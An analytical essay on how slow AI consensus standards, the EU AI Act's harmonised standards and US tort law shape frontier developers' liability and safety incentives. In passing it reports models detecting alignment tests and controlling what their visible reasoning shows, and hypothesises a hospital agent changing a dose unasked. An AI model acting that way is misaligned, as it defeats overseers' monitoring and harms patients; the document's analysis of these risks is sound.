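# How slow consensus standards shape liability and safety incentives for frontier AI

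## What are consensus standards, and how can a voluntary document affect who pays for harm?

A technical standard is a written, agreed way of making, testing, measuring or managing something. Most standards are voluntary unless a statute, regulation or contract makes them compulsory. Even voluntary standards come up in court, because a judge or jury deciding whether a company was careful enough, or whether its product was safe enough, needs something to compare it with, and a published standard is an obvious choice.

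Committees take years to write standards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, release new models within months, and the best ways of testing and controlling those models change about as fast. The standards lag is the gap between the practice in a standard and the best safety practice available at the same time. If a developer can avoid paying for harm by pointing to an outdated standard, it has less reason to spend money on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend and checking that it does. A slow standard may matter much less if following it doesn't protect the developer from paying. The effect of the lag therefore depends heavily on how much legal weight conformity with a standard carries, which ranges from none to a complete bar on the claim.

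### Who writes standards, and what "consensus" means

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish international standards, and they work jointly on AI. Their members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC publish European standards, including those the European Commission requests to support EU laws. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own standards committees.

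The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and companies can choose whether to use its frameworks. NIST developed its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which it is now revising, through public drafts, comments and workshops, and it describes this process as consensus-driven. But NIST issued the text itself, whereas a consensus standard in the strict sense is a technical document that a committee of interested parties agrees on under the rules of a standards body.

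Those rules differ. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies when to rely on private standards. Its *Revised Circular A-119* (2016) lists five features to look for in the body that wrote a standard: openness to interested parties, a balance in which no single interest dominates, due process, a route of appeal, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, points out that such criteria have no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply them differently. The label "consensus" alone is therefore weak evidence of who had a real say in a standard.

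The ISO and IEC rulebook is more exact, defining consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee's leaders judge whether the committee has reached consensus. They must hear sustained opposition and try to resolve it, but an opponent has no veto. Later the national bodies vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If only twenty participating members vote, with fourteen in favour and six against, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because 30 percent of the votes are against. A safety requirement that a sizeable minority dislikes will probably not survive this process, whatever its merits. The default periods for ballots and comments (12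 weeks on the proposal, 8 on the committee draft, 12 on the enquiry draft, 6 on the final draft) add up to 38 weeks for a document that goes through every round once, excluding drafting time.

### The documents a court may see

Finished consensus standards cover very little of what frontier developers do about safety, so the parties to a lawsuit will also cite other documents. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) sorts the likely candidates into four kinds.

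Management-system standards cover how an organisation sets its policies and objectives and establishes processes to achieve them (ISO/IEC, 2021). The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, against which an auditor can certify a company. NIST's framework is also in this category, but companies can't be certified against it. Both cover how a developer should identify risks, run tests, document decisions and follow up incidents. Neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach, so a developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that behaves badly.

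Testing standards describe how to measure properties of the model itself, such as its robustness, bias or resistance to attack. Consensus documents are least developed in this area. Much of the work appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and results, and in reports by red teams, people whose job is to make the model misbehave. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be more comfortable with a tested, stable benchmark than with something that looks like one side's advocacy.

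Operating practices apply once people are using the system, such as age checks that keep children off a chatbot or a procedure for responding to incidents. They look like ordinary precautions, so an injured person can readily argue that failing to take them was careless.

Marketing and labelling norms limit what a company may claim. In its February 2023 guidance *Keep Your AI Claims in Check*, the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against overstating what their AI can do. Standard vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, an engineering society's scale of driving-automation levels, to show that its system was at a level that requires the driver's full-time supervision. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the document as unfairly prejudicial. The judge let Tesla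 use it, but in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

Developers' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describe the dangerous capabilities that each company tests for and the safeguards that it means to apply. They are not consensus standards, because no committee agreed on them, and a court would most likely treat them as internal company policy. In Hurwitz and Lu's reading of the cases, such policies are relevant but not decisive, and a plaintiff can use a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence if the departure raised the risk. An ambitious policy does not usually create a legal duty to follow it. The plaintiff normally has to show that somebody relied on the policy or that the company's conduct increased the danger.

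### Negligence and defective products

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. It matters for frontier AI because it applies to new activities before any legislature has acted. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that while there is little regulation before release, tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is the main law governing the development of these models. He defends negligence as the main basis for liability.

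The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 six barges broke loose in New York harbour, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when B is less than P multiplied by L. The barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

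To put invented numbers on it, suppose that a $2 million safety test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss:

0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million, which is more than $2 million, so the test is due.

If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the product falls to $500,000 and the developer may skip the test. For a new kind of model, nobody knows P to within a factor of ten. A standard is tempting here because it lets a jury consider what others in the field agreed to do without having to estimate the probability. Even in *Carroll Towing*, the formula did not entirely replace custom. Hand left open whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night, and thought custom might settle that point. But he also cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner liable for having nobody aboard, although leaving ships empty was the custom of the harbour.

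Strict product liability drops the question of care. Most US states have adopted a rule, first published in 1965, under which a business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the physical harm that follows even if it took "all possible care"; CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the text. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later divided defects into three kinds:

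- a manufacturing defect, where the product departs from its intended design, as when a bolt on a truck's axle does not match the manufacturer's specification;
- a design defect, where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe;
- a warning defect, where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk, and leaving them out had the same result.

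With AI, the argument will mostly be about design, since a model that behaves dangerously tends to do so in every copy. The test for a design defect relies on "foreseeable" risks and "reasonable" alternatives, so it brings back much of the negligence analysis that strict liability was meant to leave out. A standard can then help either party. The manufacturer can use it to argue that the whole industry builds the product this way, and the injured person can use it to argue that a safer design was feasible.

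All of this assumes that an AI system counts as a product, which US courts have only begun to decide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward on that basis. The ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial court, though Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* called it a "complete game-changer". The EU has settled the question with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

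### What conformity can do for a defendant

Suppose a developer followed a standard, someone was harmed anyway, and the developer wants the court to consider that it conformed. Conformity could have any of these effects, listed from weakest to strongest.

1. No relevance. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that a manufacturer may not use its compliance with industry standards to show that a design is free of defects under the state's test of risk against utility. In the court's view such evidence proves nothing about the product and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct instead.
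2. Evidence. The jury hears about the standard and gives it whatever weight it thinks right. This is the usual position in US courts, as Hurwitz and Lu found in a survey of 107 reported cases.
3. A rebuttable presumption. The court must decide the point for the defendant unless the injured person brings enough evidence the other way. People do sometimes manage it: the plaintiffs in a Texas case against Toyota, reported in 2021, overcame a presumption of this kind.
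4. Full immunity. Once the defendant has met the conditions, it wins, however good the evidence that it should have done more. Michigan gave this protection to makers of federally approved drugs, and its supreme court upheld the statute in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour, a term that also covers rules protecting against only part of the liability.
5. Displacement of the claim. Federal law removes the state-law claim altogether, which US lawyers call preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that Congress had displaced certain state claims about medical devices that had gone through the federal regulator's premarket approval.

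Judges can admit or exclude a standard as evidence on their own authority. Presumptions, immunities and preemption normally have to come from a legislature, or from a regulator using power the legislature gave it. A standards committee cannot grant these protections, however good its standard is. Hurwitz and Lu stress that courts are reluctant to infer them where the law does not clearly grant them.

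A standard's effect on liability also depends on whether the law treats it as a minimum or a maximum. Suppose the relevant standard does not mention the $2 million test. If the standard is only a minimum, a jury can still find the developer negligent for skipping the test, but if it is a maximum, the jury can't, whatever the arithmetic shows. Standards lag is harmful mainly when the standard is a maximum, because the law then requires nothing beyond the old practice.

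US tort law normally treats safety standards as minimums, even when a statute makes them compulsory. Violating a safety statute can be enough to make a product defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while compliance is only a factor for the court to consider. Some standards, though, act as maximums. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the federal safety standard deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint and a verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that purpose.

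A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product, usually before anyone has been harmed, while a civil court decides afterwards who pays for an injury. The presumption of conformity in the EU's AI Act, for example, concerns the regulator's decision, because a model that meets certain European standards is presumed to meet the Act's own requirements. In the United States, OMB directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own rules unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that writes a standard into a regulation makes it binding. The agency may even keep an older edition in force after the committee has replaced it, if the new edition would add costs that its benefits do not justify. Unless the legislature or the regulator clearly says so, none of this determines who pays for an accident. In *Liability Rules and Standards*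 (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed how advance rules or best practices interact with liability after the fact as an open question about AI, and expected courts, agencies and legislatures to work it out over time.

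## How far do AI standards lag behind frontier models, and why?

The European Union has the best-documented record of how long AI standards take, because its AI Act relies on them and the deadlines are public. The European Commission asked for standards in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The first took legal effect in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and it covers companies' quality management rather than model behavior. The Commission has not yet requested a standard for frontier models.

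Those 41 months are a delay, which is easier to measure than how far a standard lags behind current practice. A new standard can lag badly if it omits the difficult subjects, and an old one may hardly lag at all if practice has not changed.

### Seven stages from request to citation

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests and later cites in the EU's Official Journal. In its request, the Commission names the provisions of the law that need support and sets target dates. CEN and CENELEC then pass the work to a technical committee. For AI, the committee is JTC 21, which they founded jointly in June 2021.

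The second stage is drafting, which has no fixed length. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text in working groups. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that each verb matters because "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to articles of the law, and a vague match weakens the legal benefit of following the standard.

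The draft then goes to public enquiry, which normally lasts about three months, and the national bodies collect comments and vote on it. Other groups can also comment. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including trade unions, a consumer association and a network of equality bodies. The committee then works through the comments, again with no fixed time limit. After that, the national bodies vote formally on the finished text, which normally takes about two months.

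In the sixth stage, the European Commission assesses the resulting standard. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it can't rewrite the technical content. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission described the checklist its staff will use for AI standards. For example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has the presumption of conformity.

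EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the only AI Act standard that has been through this whole process. The dates below come mainly from its CEN catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 | – |
| Draft goes to public enquiry | October 2025 | 29 |
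| Formal vote closes | June 2026 | 8 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | July 2026 | 1 |
| Citation takes effect | October 2026 | 3 |

About seven-tenths of the time EN 18286 took passed before the public saw a draft for enquiry. Even if CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had finished the remaining steps in a day, the standard would have taken 29 months. ISO lets its committees choose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months. EN 18286 took a little longer than the slowest of these, but ISO's tracks don't include an assessment by a regulator.

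### The deadlines the AI Act standards missed

The European Commission's request covered ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for systems used in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The original deadline was April 2025.

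That deadline was tight from the start. The Commission requested the standards before the Act was final, and the Official Journal published the final text only in July 2024. That left the committee about nine months to finish standards that had to match the law article by article. At ISO and IEC, the default ballots and comment periods alone take about that long.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the documents, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management because its objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives,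 whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard for quality management.

The committee missed the April deadline. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission revised its request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the committee also missed.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets them out. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry went well, there would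 be no formal vote, and the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

Some committee members objected that this weakened consensus. The boards replied that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders and that the measures were temporary. Both points are fair, but a working group that receives a nearly finished text has less influence than one that writes it, and a comment held over to the next edition doesn't change the edition that companies will follow. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. EN 18286 did eventually go to a formal vote, so the national bodies still had the final decision on that standard.

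By the summer of 2026, the delay had led the EU to change the Act. On 8 July, Parliament and the Council adopted an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union. It moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, cite both the late arrival of standards and guidance and member states' slowness in setting up their national authorities, but don't specify how much each contributed.

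Standards under the Act are voluntary, so companies could in principle have complied without them, but the legislature decided that doing so would cost too much to justify keeping the original date. It did not apply the same reasoning to general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, although the Commission had not requested any standards for those models. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

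CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286 on 30 July 2026. Its citation as a harmonised standard took effect on 14 October, and the Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The other requested standards were still in development that month. The cybersecurity draft's enquiry, for example, was due by 27 August 2025 but began on 7 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The entry lists publication for January 2027. Even if that forecast holds, the standard will miss the target that the boards set in October 2025, and the Commission will still have to assess it.

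### Why agreement takes so long

Some of the delay has ordinary causes, such as a law that changed while the committee was drafting and an international standard that turned out not to fit. Committee participants can also gain by refusing to give way, a more general cause of delay that economists have studied.

Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe (2012), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which the winner is whoever holds out longer. A simple version shows how it works. Two companies back rival test methods. Each gains V more if the committee chooses its own method than if it chooses the rival's, perhaps because its engineers already use that method. Every month of delay costs each company c. A company that holds out for another month pays c, and wins V if the rival gives up during that month. If both companies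 are undecided between holding out and giving up, the cost and the expected gain must balance, so the chance that the rival gives up in any month is c/V. Either company may be the one to give up, which makes the expected delay about:

V / (2c) months

With invented figures of V = €12 million and c = €0.5 million a month, the expected delay is 12 months. If the stakes double, so does the delay. The calculated delay doesn't depend on how hard the technical problem is, so a committee can spend a year choosing between two good methods.

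In Farrell and Simcoe's fuller model, delay tends to favor the better proposal, because each side privately knows how good its own proposal is and the side with the better one is willing to wait longer. Speeding up the process can therefore lead to worse standards. Farrell and Simcoe also consider ways to shorten the wait, such as reducing what the winner stands to gain or letting a neutral participant break the deadlock.

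*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) tests the link between stakes and delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It examines why the Task Force's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a commercial business. The Task Force publishes some documents as standards and others only for information. The informational ones go through much the same organisation but bind nobody, so participants have less reason to fight over them. Simcoe used them as a comparison group and found that commercial conflict helped explain the slowdown in standards. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a general rise in workload or complexity should have slowed both kinds of document. However, the study covers compatibility standards, where everybody needs to settle on the same technology. Companies don't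 all need to use the same safety test, so the stakes of winning may be lower, unless following the chosen test also brings legal protection.

Outsiders can't easily check whether commercial conflict slowed JTC 21. Its working documents are confidential, and its online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission answered by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But a headcount doesn't show who wrote the text or who could afford to attend every meeting. The Commission also acknowledged that consumer, environmental, labour and small-business groups struggle with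 the length of the process and the cost of taking part, even with EU grants.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked for more openness. More openness about affiliations would let researchers apply something like Simcoe's method to AI, though it might not make the committee faster.

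AI is also hard to standardise even when everyone cooperates. A test standard works if independent laboratories can follow it and get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so the standard has to define how much variation is acceptable. Models can score well on many benchmarks through superficial pattern matching, and a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in the score. Harmful behaviour can arise from particular combinations of prompts and tools that a fixed list of questions would not include. Developers also update their models often, so a result may be out of date soon after the laboratory reports it.

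No single pass mark suits every use either. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods and records, with separate documents that set thresholds for each sector. They would also redefine reproducibility, so that laboratories check whether a measured property stays stable under controlled changes instead of expecting identical outputs. Their approach looks workable for a diagnostic tool with a known job. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, because the model isn't confined to one sector and researchers still disagree about what to measure.

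### What the documents require and what alignment researchers face

EN 18286 sets out how a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for an AI system, should organise its work. CEN's October 2025 draft defines quality as the provider meeting every duty the Act places on it. Its clauses cover subjects such as management responsibility, documents, staff competence, design and development, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and serious incidents. The section on verification and validation takes up about a page, roughly half the space given to documented information. A company that did all of this properly would probably be safer than one that did not, because it would have named people responsible for risks and records to consult when something went wrong. But none of the clause headings concerns a particular dangerous behaviour or how to detect it.

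ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar emphasis. It requires an organisation to assess and treat its AI risks, consider its systems' effects on people and society, and keep improving its processes, but it lets the organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework covers measurement somewhat more fully. It groups its recommendations under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and under "measure" it recommends that a developer demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those where the system will be used. It also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use.

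That warning has become much more pressing for alignment, because the model may now recognise that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a developer ran 1,000 scenarios and saw good behaviour in all of them, at that rate only about 40 would show how the model behaves when it gives no sign of suspecting a test. The other 960 would still have some value, because a model can consider the possibility without behaving any differently. But the developer would have to find out whether the suspicion affects behaviour, for example by making the scenarios more realistic or looking for ways to reduce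 the suspicion, and then running them again.

A conscientious reader could infer some of this from the NIST framework, since a test that the model recognises is not much like ordinary use. But the framework gives no method for detecting such recognition and no level of suspicion at which a result stops counting. Under either of the management standards, a developer could plan, run and document an evaluation, and have managers review it, without asking whether the model recognised the test. The gap comes from the standards' subject matter as much as their age. EN 18286 is only months old, but its purpose is to support a legal duty about quality management in high-risk systems, not to settle how anyone should test a frontier model.

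No harmonised European standard covers frontier models themselves. European Parliament Research confirms that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, so the process that took 41 months for EN 18286 has not begun. EN 18286 may still apply to a frontier developer that supplies a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool built on its own model, but it would apply because of the tool rather than the model. Outside the harmonised system, a developer can have its organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and general security or software standards may cover parts of its work. No formal consensus standard anywhere seems to specify how safe a frontier model must be or how to establish that it is aligned. The closest documents, such as developers' own safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice, did not come from a standards committee.

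### The case for waiting

Writing such a standard sooner would not necessarily have been better. An early standard records what people believed when there was the least evidence, and companies then build their testing tools, contracts and audits around it. Any change has to go back through the committee, where those who have invested in the old method now have a reason to defend it. In war-of-attrition terms, adopting the first edition can raise the stakes in negotiating the second.

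Monitoring is a plausible example of how a standard could become outdated. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad intentions, often with the help of another model. Suppose a committee had agreed in early 2025 that this check was sufficient for a model working on its own. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Reading the reasoning remains useful, and the Institute says other methods can't yet fully replace it. But a developer certified under the hypothetical 2025 standard would have been relying on a safeguard that was getting weaker with each new model.

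This is a strong argument against fixing detailed tests and pass marks early, but a weaker one against standards that require developers to keep their tests current. Bisconti and Galisai suggest, for instance, that a standard could require libraries of simulated threats, updated periodically as new kinds of attack appear, and adversarial testing by people organisationally independent of the development team. A committee could agree on those duties now without knowing what the tests will look like in two years. Somebody would still have to decide when a library was out of date, and a committee that needs 29 months to produce a draft could not do that itself.

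## Does following a standard protect a developer in a US court?

Following a standard usually helps a developer in a US court, but the developer can still lose. The jury may hear about the standard and still decide that a careful company would have done more. Courts worked out most of this law long before AI, and lawyers usually start with a case about tugboats whose crews missed a weather forecast.

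### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges up the coast towards New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey. Four other tows had gone into the breakwater on the afternoon of the 8th, and at least three of their masters had picked up that morning's radio forecast. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither that forecast nor the worse one that evening, because their only radios were the masters' own sets, which weren't working.

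In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with them. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must have the last word on what care requires.

The case was easier than that famous line suggests, because Hand did not have to condemn a practice that everyone shared. He found that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. Where part of a trade thought a device necessary, he was ready to say that they were right and the others too slack. A suitable radio was also cheap and fairly reliable. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast, and few plaintiffs have such good evidence that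 the missing precaution would have prevented the loss.

A consensus standard records what an industry could agree on, so it can lag if the whole industry does. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, which held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though doing so was not yet industry custom, a court may find a developer negligent despite following both custom and the standard. But the precaution has to be available. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) argues that complying with industry standards is not enough if the entire industry takes too little care, but that a reasonable AI developer need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. A safeguard that a rival already uses in its products is much closer to the tugboat radio than one that exists only in a research paper.

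Suppose a frontier developer is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, and a hospital uses its model as an agent to manage medication orders. Two rival developers each run a second model that checks every action of such an agent and blocks suspicious ones. The certified developer's engineers proposed the same check, but its managers recorded the risk, accepted it and postponed the check because it would slow the product down. The agent then changes a dose without being asked, and a patient is badly injured. The developer's certificate could still be valid, because the standard lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

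In a negligence claim, the patient would compare the two rivals to the one company that gave its tugs radios. The developer's best reply might be that the rivals' checking model would have let the changed dose through, so skipping it did not cause the injury. Experts could test this by running the agent's recorded actions through a similar check, although a check built after the accident may be better at catching that particular mistake.

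### How much a standard proves

The American Law Institute's *Restatement* makes the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* a general rule. Compliance with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but it "does not preclude a finding of negligence" (quoted in Open Casebook). Custom includes standards that private organisations publish. Similarly, under New Mexico's model jury instructions (published by NMOneSource), compliance with industry standards or government rules is evidence of ordinary care but not conclusive.

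Statutes and regulations carry more weight, but mainly against defendants. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Obeying the law does not prove that the defendant was careful. Critics wanted compliance to count for more in product cases, but *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* explains that the drafters of the product liability *Restatement* largely kept the existing approach.

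A plaintiff must connect even a clear violation to the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued someone who had treated her without a medical licence, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not by itself prove careless treatment. A developer without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have a similar but stronger defence, because no general US law requires the certificate. The injured patient in the hypothetical case could not use negligence per se either, unless a statute required a check on the agent's actions.

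Hurwitz and Lu surveyed 107 cases and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely sufficient by itself. To find the cases, they searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability", then reviewed the results by hand for cases that discussed standards in substance.

The survey is better evidence of a general pattern than of how often courts rule a certain way, because a keyword search does not produce a representative sample and the survey leaves out cases that settled or ended without a reported decision. Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that they gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and drafted the two parts of the article that present the survey and apply it to AI. Hurwitz then revised the draft. The process included asking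 the model whether it had made anything up, but at least one mistake remained: a footnote merges the names of two separate cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*. The survey's main finding does not depend on that footnote and agrees with the *Restatement*.

In some cases, judges have considered how a standard was developed. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider ISO standards, partly because it trusted ISO's process for developing them. But it would not tell the jurors that violating a standard was automatically negligent. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court was more doubtful about a standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which oversees much of US standardisation, because the evidence raised questions about whether the committee had represented a broad cross-section of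 interests.

Compliance tends to help a defendant most when the plaintiff cannot offer a concrete alternative. Plaintiffs do better if they can show that the standard was inadequate or did not address the risk that injured them. The hospital patient could offer the rivals' check as an alternative and point out that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such check.

An outdated standard can still help a developer in practice, because the patient would still need an expert witness whom the judge allows to testify. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a California appeals court upheld a pretrial judgment for the defendant because the plaintiff's expert offered only his personal opinion that higher standards were warranted. An expert on AI agents could rely on the rivals' published system cards or on reports from government testers. If the rivals had kept their check secret, the expert might have little except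 the old standard and an opinion that it was too weak. *The T.J. Hooper* therefore protects better against lagging standards when companies publish their safety practices.

A developer can also lose some of the benefit of a certificate by overstating what it shows. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court in Maryland allowed expert opinions that a company had promoted its compliance with a standard without testing for it, which the court considered relevant to both negligence and breach of warranty. A developer might face a similar argument if it presented even a valid certificate for its management system as proof that its model was safe.

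### Would courts treat AI developers like doctors?

Courts have traditionally given doctors more protection. They judge a doctor largely by what competent members of the profession customarily do, so a doctor who followed accepted practice will usually win even if a jury would have preferred a safer practice. Where the profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school can also protect the doctor.

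Choi sees an argument for applying this rule to AI developers. Their methods are changing quickly, and courts would struggle to find a single reasonable practice for so many kinds of companies and uses. The rule would also require AI experts to explain their customs in court, and would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices.

The choice between the two rules could decide the hospital patient's case. Under ordinary negligence, the fact that rivals had a check is strong evidence that the developer should have had one too. Under the doctors' rule, the developer could reply that several respectable companies did without it. Custom would then be close to the most the law required, even if it lagged behind the best practice, and a standard that recorded the custom would give the developer valuable protection.

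Courts seem unlikely to go that far. Hurwitz and Lu found no strong equivalent of the doctors' rule in their standards cases. They also point out that medicine is a licensed profession with its own disciplinary bodies, while AI engineers need no licence. A medical board may hold a doctor to account for following a bad custom, but AI engineers have no such board. The rule is also losing support in medicine. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute completed a new *Restatement* of medical malpractice in 2024 that bases the standard of care on what a reasonable physician would do, with custom informing that standard but no longer determining it.

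### Design defects and the split over compliance evidence

In a product liability claim, the patient would argue that the agent's design was defective because it lacked the check. The parties might first dispute whether the jury can hear about the developer's certificate, and states disagree about that.

Pennsylvania's rule excluding compliance evidence comes from a case about a mobile scaffold. Michael Sullivan fell through its platform at work and argued that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer wanted to show that the scaffold met ANSI standards and the rules of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but the trial judge excluded that evidence. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When they asked to examine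 a scaffold, the defence lawyers first covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

*Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023) upheld the judge's decision to exclude evidence of compliance with standards, because the jury should judge the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. A manufacturer can presumably still present the features that made its product compliant. An AI developer could then show the jury how its agent's safeguards work, but without mentioning the certificate.

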